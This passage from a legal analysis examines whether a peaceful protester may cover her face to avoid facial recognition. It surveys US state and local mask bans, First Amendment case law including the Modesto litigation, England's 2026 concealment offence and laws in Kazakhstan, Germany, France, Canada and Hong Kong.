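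| California | A public offence, and a purpose of evading recognition while committing it | Misdemeanor | No offence | An offence only if the scarf served the crime |

These results depend on everyone knowing why she is wearing the scarf. A police officer has to guess, and may misjudge people with better excuses than hers. In 2019 Alabama police used the state's general ban to arrest a peaceful protester who had covered his face because it was below freezing.

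### Counties, cities and campuses

Local rules can be stricter than state law. In August 2024, Nassau County, on Long Island next to New York City, made masking in public a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail or a $1,000 fine, with exceptions for health and religion. Weeks later, police arrested a 26-year-old man who had covered his face at a protest with a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with support for Palestinians. The Marshall Project's *The Real Problem With Banning Masks at Protests* reports that police charged him only with masking. Meyers, who supports the ban, said the man in what appears to be the same arrest was in a group "mobbing a synagogue". If he was menacing worshippers, police could have charged him under ordinary criminal law, but the county's rule did not require them to show that he was.

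A disability rights group sued Nassau, arguing that people who mask for their health would constantly have to explain themselves to police. A judge dismissed the case, holding that the medical exception was enough. The marcher can wear her scarf in Queens without breaking any state law, but she risks arrest if she keeps it on when she crosses into Nassau. The village of Ballston Spa, near Albany, also has a ban.

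Modesto, California, banned face coverings at protests, with a penalty of up to six months in jail, although state law would not have punished a peaceful marcher for wearing one. In June 2025, police there arrested five people for covering their faces at a rally against immigration raids. One of them, Angel Flores, spent about 12 hours in custody, but the city attorney never charged him. A federal court blocked the ordinance in June 2026 while a lawsuit went ahead. In November, the city agreed to drop the ban on face coverings, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Modesto Over Mask Ban* (2026).

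In 2025 Texas passed a law that requires every public college and university to restrict masks during "expressive activities", which include any speech that the Constitution protects. The policies must forbid masking with intent to intimidate others, interfere with staff or police, or obstruct enforcement of the law or campus rules "by avoiding identification". A student who hides from cameras at a permitted rally isn't obstructing anything, so on a fair reading the rule doesn't apply to her. But if the university declares the rally unauthorised halfway through, she could fall under the rule, because her scarf then looks like a way to escape discipline.

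In October 2025 a federal judge blocked several parts of the Texas law, including a ban on expressive activities between 10 pm and 8 am, but not the mask rule. The University of Texas System appealed, according to PEN America, a free-expression group. Missouri legislators introduced a similar campus bill in February 2026. The University of California system also restricted masks on its campuses in 2024, after a wave of student protests.

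### Federal law

There is no general federal ban on masks at protests. In June 2025, during demonstrations in Los Angeles against immigration raids, President Trump called for a ban and for the arrest of people in masks. Legal experts told PolitiFact that he probably lacked the power to impose a ban on his own.

A federal statute dating from after the Civil War makes it a felony for two or more people to "go in disguise on the highway" to stop somebody from exercising a constitutional right. Congress aimed it at the Ku Klux Klan, and prosecutors have rarely used the part about disguises. A marcher who covers their face only to avoid facial recognition lacks the intent the statute requires.

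The Unmasking Hamas Act, a bill still pending in April 2026, would go further by allowing up to 15 years in prison for anyone in disguise who "injures, oppresses, threatens, or intimidates" a person exercising constitutional rights. It still would not apply to the marcher unless a court found that she had oppressed or intimidated a counter-protester, and the bill does not define "oppress". Near-identical bills with "Antifa" in the title lapsed after 2018 and 2024, and this one will too unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

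State legislatures are more likely to change her legal position soon. By the end of April 2026, Arizona's House had approved a bill that would punish anyone who wears a mask at a public assembly to conceal their identity, with up to 30 days in jail for a first offence. That bill would apply to her. Both chambers in Oklahoma had approved a bill that would make it a felony to join a riot while wearing a mask "without lawful excuse" to conceal one's identity. Oklahoma's definition of a riot includes three people who only threaten violence. Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey also had mask bills pending.

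### Cameras and anonymity

None of the seven state laws in the table mentions cameras, software, surveillance or anonymity. They refer to "identity" and "identification", and California's 1873 law adds "recognition", which at that time only a person could do. No legislature has exempted people who cover their faces to avoid being tracked. New Jersey's law comes closest, since it exempts masks worn "solely for medical, religious, or expressive purposes". A Guy Fawkes mask would qualify as expressive, but a plain scarf worn for privacy expresses nothing in particular. In New York, a defendant could try to argue that avoiding surveillance is a "legitimate purpose", but the question would arise only if she had committed a fairly serious crime.

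The people who pass these laws do talk about identification. "Not being able to identify these people is a problem," Senator Larry Luick told North Dakota's Senate, according to Dave Thompson's 2025 radio report *'Mask bill' passes Senate*. Meyers testified that mask bans matter more now because people use masks to escape face recognition and other surveillance. On that view, a mask law is partly a way to keep surveillance cameras useful, and a marcher's wish to avoid being identified is a reason to ban her mask.

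Mask laws respond to a real problem. After protesters occupied a building at Columbia University in 2024, the Manhattan district attorney dropped 31 of 46 trespass cases for lack of evidence, and according to Meyers he cited the difficulty of identifying people in masks. She also argues that police have less reason to use more invasive surveillance if protesters' faces are bare. That is possible, but the statutes don't require police to give up other surveillance in return. Police can still track phones, use plate readers and search social media whether or not the crowd is masked.

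A mask ban may also help private snoopers more than police. A Marshall Project reporter ran his own photograph through PimEyes, a face search engine that anyone can use for a small fee, and it found his old yearbook and conference pictures. A photograph of him in a mask returned only strangers. Clearview AI, which sells to police and governments, advertises that its software can identify people in masks. One reporter's test and one company's sales claim are only suggestive evidence. If the pattern holds more widely, the protection a marcher loses by obeying a mask law is mostly against people who want to publish her name and get her fired.

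## Does the US Constitution protect a masked protester?

The US Supreme Court has never decided whether a state may punish a peaceful protester for covering her face. Lower courts have disagreed since the 1970s, mostly in cases about Iranian students or the Ku Klux Klan, over whether the First Amendment, which forbids governments to abridge freedom of speech and assembly, protects her. If it does, she has a constitutional right to hide her face, and a judge in Virginia or North Carolina would have to dismiss her charge even though she broke the state's mask law.

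A protester who covers her face with a scarf could claim constitutional protection in two ways. She could argue that the scarf is itself a message, as an armband or a flag can be, or that it lets her protest anonymously and that anonymity is part of the freedom to speak and assemble. The anonymity argument suits her much better if the scarf is plain and she wears it to defeat cameras.

### From membership lists to faces

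The anonymity argument starts with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to drive the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, out of the state, and a state court ordered the group to hand over its members' names and addresses. The group refused, and showed that members had lost jobs and received threats after earlier disclosures. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the NAACP. Alabama had objected that any reprisals would come from private people, but the justices held the state responsible because its order would prompt them.

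The Court later protected anonymous leaflets. In *Talley v. California* (1960), it struck down a Los Angeles ban on handbills that didn't name their authors. *Smile for the surveillance state*, Mitchell's commentary for the free-speech group FIRE, recalls that Manuel Talley was calling for a boycott of merchants whose suppliers discriminated in hiring. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Ohio said it needed names to trace fraud and libel. The majority replied that the state could enforce its existing laws against false campaign statements.

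The Supreme Court's anonymous speech cases did not involve people who covered their faces. Margaret McIntyre handed out her leaflets in person at a public meeting, where anyone who knew her could recognize her. The closest precedent is probably *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), in which the Court struck down a Colorado rule that made people wear name badges while they collected signatures for ballot initiatives. The collectors showed their faces to strangers, but the Court still recognized their interest in withholding their names. To extend that ruling to a scarf, a marcher would have to show that making her bare her face is much like making her wear a name badge. That would have been a hard argument in 1999, before strangers could use facial recognition to learn her name.

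The Court also held in *Doe v. Reed* (2010) that Washington State could generally publish the names of people who sign referendum petitions, although signers could win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. Justice Antonin Scalia added that democracy depends on people having the courage to take political positions in public. That is probably the best reason to treat a march differently from a leaflet, since marchers persuade others partly by showing that they are willing to be seen.

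### Courts that protected masked protesters

In the late 1970s, Iranian students in the United States often covered their faces when they demonstrated against the Shah, because they feared that his government would punish them or their families. Police in San Francisco arrested several of them outside the Iranian consulate. In *Ghafari v. Municipal Court* (1978), a California appeals court struck down the state's general mask ban, calling anonymity "essential to the exercise of constitutional rights". The judges also reasoned that police already had plenty of laws to use against violence and disorder. (California's 1873 law is a separate statute and still stands.)

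A federal judge in Texas reached a similar result that year in *Aryan v. Mackey*, a case about Iranian students and a university rule that restricted masked protests. He thought the masks themselves also had meaning because they had "become a symbol of opposition".

In *American Knights v. City of Goshen* (1999), a Klan group challenged an Indiana city's ban on wearing masks to conceal one's identity. The federal judge ruled for the Klan, finding that the Constitution protects members' anonymity when past harassment makes it likely that exposure would damage the group's advocacy. The principle that protects dissidents from the Shah also protects the Klan, because courts can't apply a free-speech rule according to the speakers' politics.

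According to ICNL, the judges in all three cases relied on *NAACP v. Alabama*. This helps the marcher but also weakens her case, because the protesters in those cases could point to a particular danger and she has only a general wish not to be identified. A strict judge might ask her for evidence of reprisals against people like her, and she could probably find some. ICNL describes organised campaigns to publish the names of protesters against the war in Gaza, which led to firings, withdrawn job offers and death threats.

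### Courts that upheld the bans

In *State v. Miller* (1990), Georgia's Supreme Court upheld the state's mask ban in the case of a Klansman who had worn his hood and mask in public. "A nameless, faceless figure strikes terror in the human heart," the judges wrote. They distinguished the case from *NAACP v. Alabama* because the law neither forced the Klan to reveal its membership nor stopped it from meeting in private.

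Georgia's judges upheld the statute by adding the condition that the wearer has reason to know others will fear intimidation. The ruling therefore gives little support to a law like North Carolina's, which has no such condition. The condition also makes a marcher's liability depend partly on how other people are likely to react. A prosecutor might argue that two hundred people in black balaclavas meet it, even though one woman in a scarf would not.

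Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld that state's mask ban in *Hernandez v. Commonwealth* (1991), another Klan case. The most influential ruling for the bans is *Church of the American Knights of the Ku Klux Klan v. Kerik* (2004), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. New York City had refused a Klan group a permit to parade in masks because of the state's 1845 mask ban. The judges accepted that the robe, hood and mask together expressed support for the Klan. But they called the mask's expressive force "redundant" because they thought it added nothing to the robe and hood.

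The judges also rejected the anonymity argument. They noted that the Supreme Court had never recognised a right to conceal one's appearance at a demonstration. They reasoned that a law does not raise a First Amendment problem every time it makes somebody less willing to speak, and that the Constitution does not guarantee speakers "ideal conditions". ACLU of Northern California's *Reply to Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), written for the challengers in a case against the city of Modesto, dismisses the remark about the Supreme Court as dicta, a comment that the decision did not depend on. This seems too quick, because the Klan group had claimed a right to demonstrate anonymously, and the judges could not have upheld the law without rejecting that claim.

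Few of these rulings bind courts elsewhere, so the marcher's chances depend on where the police arrest her.

| Ruling | Who wanted to wear masks | Result | Courts that must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghafari* (1978) | Iranian students | Struck down California's general ban | California trial courts |
| *Aryan* (1978) | Iranian students | Struck down a university rule | None |
| *Miller* (1990) | A Klansman | Upheld Georgia's ban after narrowing it | All Georgia state courts |
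| *Hernandez* (1991) | A Klansman | Upheld Virginia's ban | Virginia trial courts |
| *Goshen* (1999) | A Klan group | Struck down a city ban | None |
| *Kerik* (2004) | A Klan group | Upheld New York's ban | Federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |

### Is the mask a message?

Both sides in the Modesto case argued at length over the constitutional tests. The ACLU sued in March 2026 on behalf of a journalists' union and three protesters, including Angel Flores, one of the five people police arrested in 2025.

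Courts treat clothing as expression if the wearer intends a particular message and people who see it would very probably understand it. Black armbands worn to protest the Vietnam War met this test. If a law restricts conduct that has no message, the government needs only a rational reason for it and almost always has one. The City of Modesto's *City Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites a 2019 appeals ruling about baristas who served coffee in bikinis. The baristas said they were expressing female empowerment, but the judges doubted that customers would understand that message. Flores said he wore his skull mask for comfort and because it was part of who he was. Another plaintiff wore a keffiyeh, which the city said she could still wear around her head or neck.

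The marcher would do badly on this test, since nobody could guess a message from a plain scarf. She could write "No face recognition" on it, but a judge who followed *Kerik* might well say that she could put the slogan on a placard instead. That reasoning is the weakest part of *Kerik*, because protesters repeat themselves all the time, and a city could not ban banners just because the marchers were already chanting the same words.

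To avoid the test, the ACLU argued that the court should treat Modesto's ordinance as a restriction on protest, whatever any one mask meant, because it applied only at demonstrations. This is convincing for Modesto, but it doesn't help someone in Virginia or North Carolina, where the mask laws apply to shoppers too. A legislature can therefore make this argument harder for protesters by banning masks for everybody, though a wider ban is more difficult to justify on other grounds.

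### Is the ban neutral?

A law that targets speech because of its content must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. Few laws meet this standard. Content-neutral laws face a less demanding test.

In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the ACLU of Northern California argued that Modesto's ban targeted the far-right Proud Boys and the loose anti-fascist movement known as Antifa, and that the council's records "fixate" on them. The council adopted the ban just before a 2019 "Straight Pride" event that it expected both groups to attend. The ban's medical exception excluded balaclavas and ski masks, which the city associated with the two groups. The city replied that the groups are political opposites and that it was responding to their violence, not their views.

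The city had the stronger argument on motive, because a council may respond to violence even if the violent people have political opinions. Its exceptions were harder to defend. People could wear a costume that completely hid their faces if the mask was necessary to the costume's message, so an inflatable frog costume was legal but covering one's face with a bandana was a crime. Police officers had to decide which costumes had a message. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law that treats speakers differently according to what they say can be content based even if its authors had innocent motives. The judges in *Kerik*, which was decided before *Reed*, let New York exempt masquerade parties because legislators could think parties less dangerous than other masked gatherings. The Supreme Court narrowed *Reed* in 2022, when it held that a rule about billboards is not content based merely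 because an official has to read the sign to apply it.

Most state mask laws would probably count as neutral. Legislators may have had the Klan in mind, but they wrote general bans and made exceptions for Halloween or theatre, which have little to do with politics.

### How closely must the law fit its purpose?

A neutral law that burdens expression must serve an important interest, such as public safety, without burdening much more speech than necessary. The marcher's case is strongest on the second requirement, because a general mask ban applies to every peaceful person in a crowd so that police can identify the few who break windows.

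The city argued that it did not have to choose the least restrictive measure, and that it was enough that its aim "would be achieved less effectively" without the ban. It added that laws against riot and vandalism help only after the damage is done. The ACLU responded by citing an earlier appeals ruling that police who expect violence must arrest the people who commit it and may not suppress lawful protest as a precaution. It also cited *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which the Supreme Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones outside Massachusetts abortion clinics and wrote that "the prime objective of the First Amendment is not efficiency".

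Modesto offered weak evidence for its mask ban. The city said protests had become less violent since it passed restrictions on bats, body armour and masks, and that thousands of people had marched in March 2026 without an arrest. But nobody can tell how much the mask ban contributed, because the city banned the other items too. The city also cited violence at Straight Pride events in 2020 and 2022 as proof that it needed the ban, although a mask ban was already in force in both years.

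The challengers' answer is also incomplete. Police can arrest only the offenders they can catch or identify, and a masked vandal who runs into a crowd may get away unidentified. The Manhattan trespass cases that prosecutors dropped in 2024 suggest that this is a real problem. It could justify a narrower law, like New York's 2025 offence of masking to evade arrest for a fairly serious crime, or a rule that people must uncover their faces on arrest. It is a weaker justification for arresting someone who has only worn a mask.

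The outcome also depends on how the case reaches court. The ACLU asked the judge to block Modesto's rule for everyone. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, challengers who ask for this must weigh a law's unconstitutional uses against its constitutional ones. A mask law has many constitutional uses, because some masked people threaten others. A marcher who has been arrested needs to show only that the law is unconstitutional as applied to her, but she can't bring this kind of challenge before her arrest.

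### When a bare face gives away a name

When the Second Circuit decided *Kerik* in 2004, a protester who bared her face showed it to the people around her and perhaps to television viewers, but hardly any of them could name her. The judges could reasonably treat appearance and identity as separate. Now, the ACLU told the Modesto court, anyone can identify a person almost instantly from one photograph of their face. One ACLU witness, an immigrant from Saudi Arabia who used only the initials F.B., feared that the US government would detain and deport them for supporting Palestinians. Modesto acknowledged using cameras and drones at protests.

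This weakens the part of *Kerik* that relied on the lack of any right to conceal one's appearance. If a face reveals a name, a law that forces people to show their faces has much the same effect as a law requiring name badges or the disclosure of membership lists, and the Supreme Court has struck down both kinds.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) strengthens the comparison. The Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities report their major donors to the state. California wanted the names on file in case it later had to investigate a charity for fraud, but it rarely used them. The justices objected to collecting everybody's information for the sake of a few investigations, and held that the risk of deterring people from joining was enough to require a close fit between the rule and its purpose. A mask ban backed by face recognition looks similar, because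 it makes a whole crowd identifiable in case somebody in it commits a crime. *Bonta* is also in tension with the court's relaxed view in *Kerik* of laws that make people less willing to speak.

A state could answer that a mask ban does not require anybody to report a name, and that any exposure comes from whoever runs the software. *NAACP v. Alabama* is a good reply to that if the state's order is what makes the exposure possible. The state could also say that the Klan members in *Kerik* feared recognition too, and lost. Or it could argue that face recognition makes bare faces more useful to police, so its own interest has grown along with the marcher's. That is true, but the extra usefulness comes mostly from identifying everyone, including people the police have no reason to look for, which makes the law fit the state's interest less closely.

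Modesto's lawyers argued instead that nobody can expect anonymity in a street full of phones, doorbell cameras and police cameras, and they dismissed *Ghafari* partly because it predates the iPhone. On this view, a government could weaken the right to anonymity by installing more cameras. The argument also fits badly with the city's reason for the ban, which was that masks did keep people anonymous.

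I have found no appellate ruling that directly addresses whether face recognition strengthens a protester's claim to wear a mask. Mitchell wrote in 2025 that higher courts had barely addressed the role of masks in a world of constant cameras. *Can States Prohibit Federal Law Enforcement from Masking on the Job?* (Lavender, 2025) lists scholarly articles on civilian mask laws, including Nicholas Doherty's *Anti-Masking Statutes and Anonymous Protest in the Age of Surveillance* (2020). Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that masks at protests remain an "unresolved First Amendment question" (Fernando, 2025, *How covering your face became a constitutional matter*). He added that the Supreme Court has clearly recognised a right to anonymity. Timothy Zick, of William and Mary Law School, considers protecting masks part of protecting peaceful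 protest.

### Nassau, Modesto and the campuses

The failed disability lawsuit against Nassau County's ban settled little for protesters, because it was decided on the medical exemption and no exemption covers the marcher. She would have trouble in a federal court there, because *Kerik* binds it. New York's state courts don't have to follow *Kerik*, so she might do better raising the Constitution as a defence to a criminal charge in state court.

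The protesters won in Modesto. The ACLU sued in state court, and the city moved the case to federal court. The two sides exchanged written arguments about *Kerik* and *Ghafari* before the hearing, which was set for 30 June 2026. Judge John Mendez ruled for the challengers from the bench and refused to let the city keep enforcing the ban during an appeal, according to *Federal judge blocks Modesto PPE ban that put journalists at risk*, a report by SPJ NorCal, a journalists' association that supported the suit. The ACLU of Northern California's summary, *Pacific Media Workers Guild et al v City of Modesto et al*, says that he acknowledged the personal and professional risks of expressing views the government dislikes, and accepted that anonymity can be essential to free expression. The summary does not mention face recognition.

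The city appealed, then dropped its appeal in November and agreed to settle. Besides ending the mask ban, the city will let protesters wear ordinary bicycle helmets and exempt journalists from its rules on protective equipment. Bats, blades and glass bottles remain illegal at protests. Zhong (2026) reports in *Modesto drops mask ban at protests, settles months-long lawsuit over the policy* that the city put the legal fees for the case at $824,613, and that the settlement includes $366,455 for the challengers' lawyers.

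Those costs may discourage other cities more than the ruling does. Mendez's decision was preliminary and does not bind other judges. Because the city dropped its appeal, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, never ruled on protesters' masks. Courts have begun ruling on state laws that forbid police officers to wear masks, but those cases depend mostly on whether a state may regulate federal agents.

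The First Amendment restricts only governments, so it does not directly limit mask bans at private universities. Barnard College agreed in July 2025 to prohibit masks at protests to settle a lawsuit over antisemitism. Columbia University agreed to a mask ban that year in exchange for the release of $400 million in frozen federal funding, according to Mitchell. A Barnard student probably has no constitutional claim against the college, but a Columbia student might have one against the federal government, since the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private organisations into suppressing speech for them. The Columbia student would have to prove that the ban resulted from government pressure rather than the university's own judgment.

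## How do other countries and human rights bodies treat covered faces?

Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to conceal your identity in an area that police have designated because of a protest. Many other governments restrict covered faces, some only at protests and some in every public place. Most of these legislators had balaclavas or Islamic veils in mind, but the wording of a 2025 law in Kazakhstan seems to refer to face recognition.

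### The older English power

English police could already order people to take their masks off. Under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, an officer of inspector rank or above can authorise the power for an area where they expect offences. Uniformed officers there can then make a person remove anything they reasonably believe she is wearing "wholly or mainly" to conceal her identity, and can seize it. Refusing can lead to a month in prison or a £1,000 fine. A marcher who wears a scarf only to defeat cameras therefore commits no offence under this section unless she refuses an officer's order to remove it.

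The government thought this left a loophole. Its factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes protesters who take off a mask when told to, then put it back on in another part of the crowd. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025), a commentary on the bill by a doctoral researcher in protest law, reports the police complaint that officers could not then tell who had already received an order.

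### The 2026 offence

Sections 157 to 159 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* make it illegal simply to wear a mask inside a designated area. An inspector can designate an area if they reasonably believe that a protest is happening or may happen there, that it is likely to involve offences or already has, and that designating the area is expedient to prevent or limit them. The designation lasts up to 24 hours, and a superintendent can extend it once for another 24 hours because of offences connected with the protest. The inspector must record the grounds in writing, inform a superintendent and take all reasonable steps to tell the public, but does not need a judge's approval. The expected offences need not be violent or serious, so expected road-blocking could be enough.

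Anyone in a public place inside the area then commits an offence by "wearing or otherwise using an item that conceals their identity or another person's identity". The maximum penalty is the same as for refusing an order under the older power. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the marcher meant to conceal her identity, only that her scarf did so. They don't have to prove that she was protesting either, so a shopper who pulls up her scarf against the wind could commit the offence. She could do so even if she had not heard of the designation, provided the police took reasonable steps to publicise it.

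The Act allows three defences: the health of the wearer or others, religious observance, and the wearer's work. Avoiding cameras is not a defence, nor is fear of online exposure or reprisals. The Act also has no general defence of reasonable excuse, so the marcher has no defence under the Act itself. Anyone relying on a defence must prove it on the balance of probabilities. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide from the civil liberties group Liberty, a defence helps only after arrest or when someone decides whether to charge the wearer, so police can still arrest a woman in a niqab or a patient in a surgical mask.

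The same Act gives a protester who carries a flare a wider and easier defence than one who covers her face. The protester with the flare can plead any reasonable excuse, and once she produces some evidence of it, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. It is hard to see why the defences should differ in this way.

### Parliament's answer on cameras

The marcher's reason for covering her face came up before the law passed. In January 2026 Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs Big Brother Watch, listed people he thought had good reasons to hide their identity at a protest, including critics of hostile foreign states, survivors of sexual violence and people who don't want face recognition run on them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record, he asked Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, what people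 outside the three categories should do. Hanson said they could "decide to either protest or not protest", and that police would not designate most peaceful protests.

Strasburger then proposed a defence of reasonable excuse. A peer who supported him gave the example of an Iranian dissident who fears reprisals, according to the debate record on the parliamentary monitoring site Westminster Brief. The Lords rejected the defence by 172 votes to 88 on 9 March (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

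Such fears have a basis in past cases. Whetton recalls that police kept 66 records of protests attended by John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019 that keeping them indefinitely breached his right to private life. In another case, police admitted sending video of a disabled anti-fracking protester to the government department that pays disability benefits.

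Lord Marks, another Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that the new offence could only be meant to let the authorities use live face recognition to monitor demonstrations. That goes too far, because a bare face also helps a witness or an officer watching street video, and the government's stated aim was to stop masked offenders from escaping conviction. The distinction may matter little to marchers, though, because the Act doesn't stop a force from designating an area and scanning the crowd on the same day. The Metropolitan Police used live recognition at a London march in May.

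### The first months

One of the first designations was in Dover, where Kent Police announced a 24-hour order from 9 am on 25 July 2026. It covered many council wards in and around the town, including several villages. Police said they would ask people who covered their faces "without legitimate reason" to uncover them or risk arrest.

About 150 protesters and 300 counter-protesters turned out in Bristol two weeks later. Police arrested ten people, six of them on suspicion of concealing their identity, which was the only suspected offence for three of the six, according to Avon and Somerset Police's *Multiple arrests made following a protest in Bristol* (2026). Officers had announced the rule through loudhailers and given people a chance to comply. The superintendent in charge called it "a challenging law to carry out" in a large crowd, but said her commanders had seen fewer covered faces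 than they might have at earlier protests. The force had said in its notice the day before, *New policing powers to be utilised at city centre protest* (2026), that it would film from drones and might pursue offenders afterwards instead of arresting them on the spot. The notice does not mention face recognition, but drone footage of uncovered faces is useful for a retrospective search.

In September, two protests drew the kind of crowd ministers had in mind when they proposed the law. About 150 people, many with covered faces, arrived at the Port of Dover without notice early one Saturday. The next evening more than 200, many of them masked and in black, tried to block coaches carrying migrants from a harbour in Portsmouth. Police used batons and an incapacitant spray in Portsmouth but made no arrests at either place on the day, according to the policing minister's statement to Parliament,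 Sarah Jones's *South Coast protests* (2026). The Act lets an inspector designate an area by word of mouth while a protest is under way, but it would be harder to publicise the rule to an angry crowd at night and then arrest dozens of people under it.

Hampshire police warned people before the next Portsmouth protests, on 12 September, and demonstrators on both sides came without masks. Hits Radio's *Portsmouth protests appear to pass peacefully* describes officers stopping a man on a mobility scooter who was wearing a plastic mask. He took it off and went on his way. The offence seems to deter people most effectively when they read police announcements, but those people are probably not the ones who frightened Portsmouth the week before.

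These forces all gave people a chance to unmask, which the Act does not require. Even what the public is told can be wrong. When the Metropolitan Police designated part of London on 25 October, Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026) reported the force as saying that officers could order people to remove coverings worn wholly or mainly to conceal identity, which is the test in the 1994 power. A marcher who relied on the report might think she could stay masked until an officer told her to unmask, when she was already committing an offence.

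Local rules may add to this. Nottingham approved a restriction, starting on 15 September, aimed at the intimidating use of face coverings, according to West Bridgford Wire's *Nottingham face-covering restriction approved to start on 15 September* (2026).

### Kazakhstan and the word "recognition"

In June 2025, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan signed a law that bans clothing in public places if it "interferes with facial recognition", in the words of English-language reports. If that phrase refers to software, the law bans clothing that hides people's faces from machines.

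The Russian text of Kazakhstan's law bans items of clothing *prepyatstvuyushchikh raspoznavaniyu litsa*, literally "hindering recognition of the face". Engineers use the noun *raspoznavanie* for speech and face recognition, while the everyday word for recognising a friend is *uznavanie*. But *raspoznavanie* can also mean making something out or identifying it, by eye or otherwise, and the clause mentions neither cameras nor software. The exceptions for medical needs, bad weather, work duties, civil defence, and sporting and cultural events are typical of ordinary face-covering bans, and the debate beforehand was mostly about the niqab. Tokayev had said that Kazakhs would do better to wear national dress than black robes that hide the face. Legislators probably meant that anyone, including an officer with a camera, should be able to make out a person's face.

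A cap or shirt with an adversarial pattern that leaves the whole face visible would be illegal under the software reading but not under the ordinary reading, by which the wearer has hidden nothing.

Police in Kazakh cities run large camera networks, usually called Safe City systems, and some of the cameras are linked to face recognition. The ban makes those systems more useful, whether or not lawmakers intended this. The marcher could lawfully wear her scarf in Almaty in January, when she could cite the cold, but not in July.

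### Four other models

Germany has punished disguise at assemblies since 1985. The federal Assembly Act forbids people to attend an outdoor demonstration, or travel to one, disguised in a way that can prevent their identification and, judging by the circumstances, is meant to. The penalty is up to a year in prison or a fine. Masks, face paint and false beards can all count as disguises. The authority responsible for the assembly can grant exceptions.

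German courts have disagreed over whether a marcher commits an offence if she covers her face only so that political opponents cannot photograph and name her. Under the wording of the federal statute she does, because she intends to prevent identification. Judges who would acquit her reason that the legislature wanted to help police identify offenders, not to help extremists compile lists of enemies. The German states can now write their own assembly laws, and Berlin's, from 2021, is closer to that view. It covers objects meant to prevent the authorities from identifying someone in order to prosecute an offence. A marcher who fears an employer or a face search website has a much better case under that wording. Her case is weaker if she fears the police, though she could still argue that she had committed no offence for them to prosecute.

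France has two laws against covering the face. The first, in force since April 2011, bans clothing intended to conceal the face in all public spaces. The penalty is a fine of up to €150, a citizenship course or both. Exceptions cover health, work, sport, festivals, and artistic or traditional events. In 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests, Parliament added a heavier offence for demonstrations. Anyone who deliberately hides all or part of their face without a legitimate reason, in or right beside a demonstration where there is disorder or a risk of it, can be punished with a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. This applies even to people who take no part in the disorder.

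The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck down another part of the 2019 law but upheld the mask offence. It reasoned that by punishing deliberate concealment, the legislature was targeting people who mean to prevent their identification. A marcher who covers her face for privacy could argue that she has a "legitimate reason", but a court may hesitate to accept this because the offence targets the intention to avoid identification.

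Canada punishes people for wearing masks at a gathering only if the gathering has become criminal. Since 2013, people who mask themselves to conceal their identity without lawful excuse have faced up to ten years in prison for taking part in a riot, instead of two, and up to five years for taking part in an unlawful assembly. A gathering becomes an unlawful assembly if at least three people with a common purpose make others nearby reasonably fear a tumultuous disturbance, so a peaceful masked marcher could face charges because of how the people around her behave.

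Montreal went further in May 2012, during a long student strike, by forbidding people at demonstrations to cover their faces without a reasonable excuse. Julien Villeneuve, a philosophy teacher who attended the protests in a panda costume as Anarchopanda, challenged the by-law. In 2016 Quebec's Superior Court struck down the mask rule as unreasonable and an unjustified limit on free expression and peaceful assembly. The exception for reasonable excuses was not enough to make the rule valid, because police officers in the street would have decided what was reasonable.

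Hong Kong's courts accepted a broader ban. In October 2019, during mass protests, the government used a 1922 emergency ordinance to forbid face coverings likely to prevent identification at public gatherings, including lawful ones. The penalty was up to a year in prison and a HK$25,000 fine. Defendants could plead a reasonable excuse, and the listed examples were work, religion and existing medical conditions.

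A trial court found the ban unconstitutional that November. The Court of Appeal then upheld it for unlawful and unauthorised gatherings but not for lawful ones, and it struck down a separate power that let police order people to remove masks in any public place. In December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal also upheld the ban on masks at lawful gatherings. The judges accepted that the ban limited protesters' rights, but they gave great weight to the violence of the previous year, which had often grown out of peaceful marches, and to how masks emboldened offenders and helped them escape. Protesters could still march with their faces uncovered. By then, pandemic rules required people in Hong Kong to wear masks in public.

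The Hong Kong court relied on months of serious violence, whereas an English inspector needs only to believe that a protest is likely to involve offences.

| Law | Where it applies | What can excuse a covered face | The marcher's scarf at a peaceful protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2026 | Areas that police designate, for up to 48 hours | Health, religion, work | An offence inside the area |
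| Kazakhstan, 2025 | All public places | Weather, medical needs, work, sport, culture and a few others | Illegal unless it is cold |
| Germany, federal act | Outdoor assemblies and the journey there | Official permission | An offence on the wording |
| France, 2010 | All public places | Health, work, sport, festivals, art, tradition | A fine |
| France, 2019 | Demonstrations with actual or likely disorder | Any legitimate reason | An offence if others cause or threaten disorder, unless a court accepts her reason |
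| Canada, 2013 | Riots and unlawful assemblies | Lawful excuse | No offence |
| Hong Kong, 2019 | Public gatherings, lawful or not | Any reasonable excuse | An offence unless a court accepts her reason |

### The United Nations standard

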